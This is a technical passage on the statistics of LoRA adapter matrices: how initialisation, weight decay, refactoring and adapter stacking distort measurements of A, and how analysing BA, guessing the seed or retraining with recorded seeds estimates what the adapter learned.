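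The init_lora_weights field usually identifies such a start, but other software may not use that field. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.components._peft.lora* lists "xavier" and "uniform" as options for A. The usual Xavier rule gives the entries a variance of 2/(n + r), which makes A's entries about 2.4 times larger than PEFT's default does. For embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors, PEFT reverses its usual default and starts A at zero and B at random values.

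Some methods compute the starting values of A and B from the pretrained weights W0. PiSSA, for example, uses the strongest singular directions of W0 and removes that part from the frozen weights. PEFT can convert the result to an ordinary LoRA adapter by subtracting the initial product from the trained one, which doubles the rank. The converted file contains both the initial and trained matrices, so in this unusual case a reader can recover A0.

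Weight decay can hide movement by shrinking A. At a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay setting of 0.1, it removes about 18 percent of A0 over 10,000 steps. If random movement restored the lost norm, A's norm would be exactly √(r/3), even though its relative displacement would be 0.60. Decay can also bring entries that had moved outside the standard range back into it.

The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value avoids this problem because uniform shrinkage doesn't change it. For an untouched A with 4,096 inputs, the ratio is about 1.13 at rank 16 and 1.67 at rank 256. The ratio also works when the scale of the random starting values is unknown, provided the entries are independent and have the same variance.

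Refactoring is harder to correct for, since many pairs of matrices can produce the same BA. PEFT's function for combining adapters uses a singular value decomposition by default, which replaces the original A. One sign of this is that A's rows are almost exactly orthogonal, whereas the cosine between two rows of a random A with 4,096 inputs typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

Combining adapters by stacking their matrices can make A look strongly trained even when it has barely moved. Suppose two rank-16 adapters share a seed, neither A has moved much, and someone stacks them into a rank-32 adapter without rescaling. Because both A matrices started from the same values, each row of the stacked A nearly duplicates another, so half of its singular values are near 0.82 and the other half are near zero.

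Even a singular value that stands out may have little to do with the task. If most inputs share a strong common direction, A can learn that direction from almost any training data.

### Analysing BA and retraining

The change s·BA is better to study than A alone because it stays the same when someone factors the adapter into different A and B matrices, provided the multiplier s is right. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) compares these products for this reason. When the paper compresses a sum of adapters, the new matrices already include the multiplier, so it warns against applying the multiplier again on loading.

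BA also reflects what B has learned. In the rank-256 rsLoRA adapter above, A's singular values barely reveal v, but the leading input direction of BA has a cosine of 0.50 with v, as calculated earlier, compared with about 0.016 for a random direction. Multiplying by B keeps the combination of A's rows that responds to v and drops the rest. If the adapter was merged into the model, subtracting W0 from the merged weights recovers s·BA, apart from rounding errors.

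That leading direction still contains a large random part from A0. Separating the two requires either the original A0 or more adapters. Guessing the seed sometimes recovers A0, since people often use simple values such as 0 or 42. A correct guess is easy to recognise from the cosine between the guessed A0 and A, treating each matrix as one long vector. For rank-16 matrices with 4,096 inputs, unrelated matrices have a cosine of about 0.004, while the true A0 would have a cosine of 0.71 with A even at a relative displacement of 1. Even the correct seed can fail to reproduce A0 if the software version, the hardware or the order in which the program created the layers differs from the original run.

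Another adapter trained from the same seed can also help estimate how far A moved. If both A matrices moved equally far from A0, in directions at right angles to A0 and to each other, the cosine between the two matrices is 1/(1 + d²), where d is the relative displacement. A cosine of 0.9 then implies a displacement of about 0.33. If the two matrices moved partly in the same direction, this estimate is too low.

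The most reliable approach is to retrain the adapter several times with recorded seeds, saving A0 each time and matching the original's data, rank, multiplier, optimiser and learning rate as closely as possible. Subtracting A0 from the trained A gives the actual displacement for each run, and comparing the runs shows how much the entry, norm and singular-value tests vary by chance. Further runs on unrelated data would show which directions A learns regardless of the task.

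These runs have to start from the same pretrained model. Kawamoto and colleagues trained adapters on seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The versions had the same architecture but different pretrained weights. For a simplified case with 12 layers, their theory limits the typical cosine between adapters for the same task on different versions to about 0.007. Independent runs on one version tend to have a positive cosine, because they begin with the same task gradient. Their proof covers gradient flow with a fixed gradient, not AdamW. In their experiments, however, cosines reliably identified which version an adapter was trained on.

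Averaging the product BA over several seeds reduces the random part. In the rank-256 rsLoRA example, the input directions of two runs would have a cosine of about 0.25 with each other, and each would have a cosine of about 0.50 with v. Averaging BA over ten runs would raise the cosine with v to about 0.88. Averaging the A matrices would not work as well, because each row of A has a different random response to v in each run, and these responses tend to cancel.
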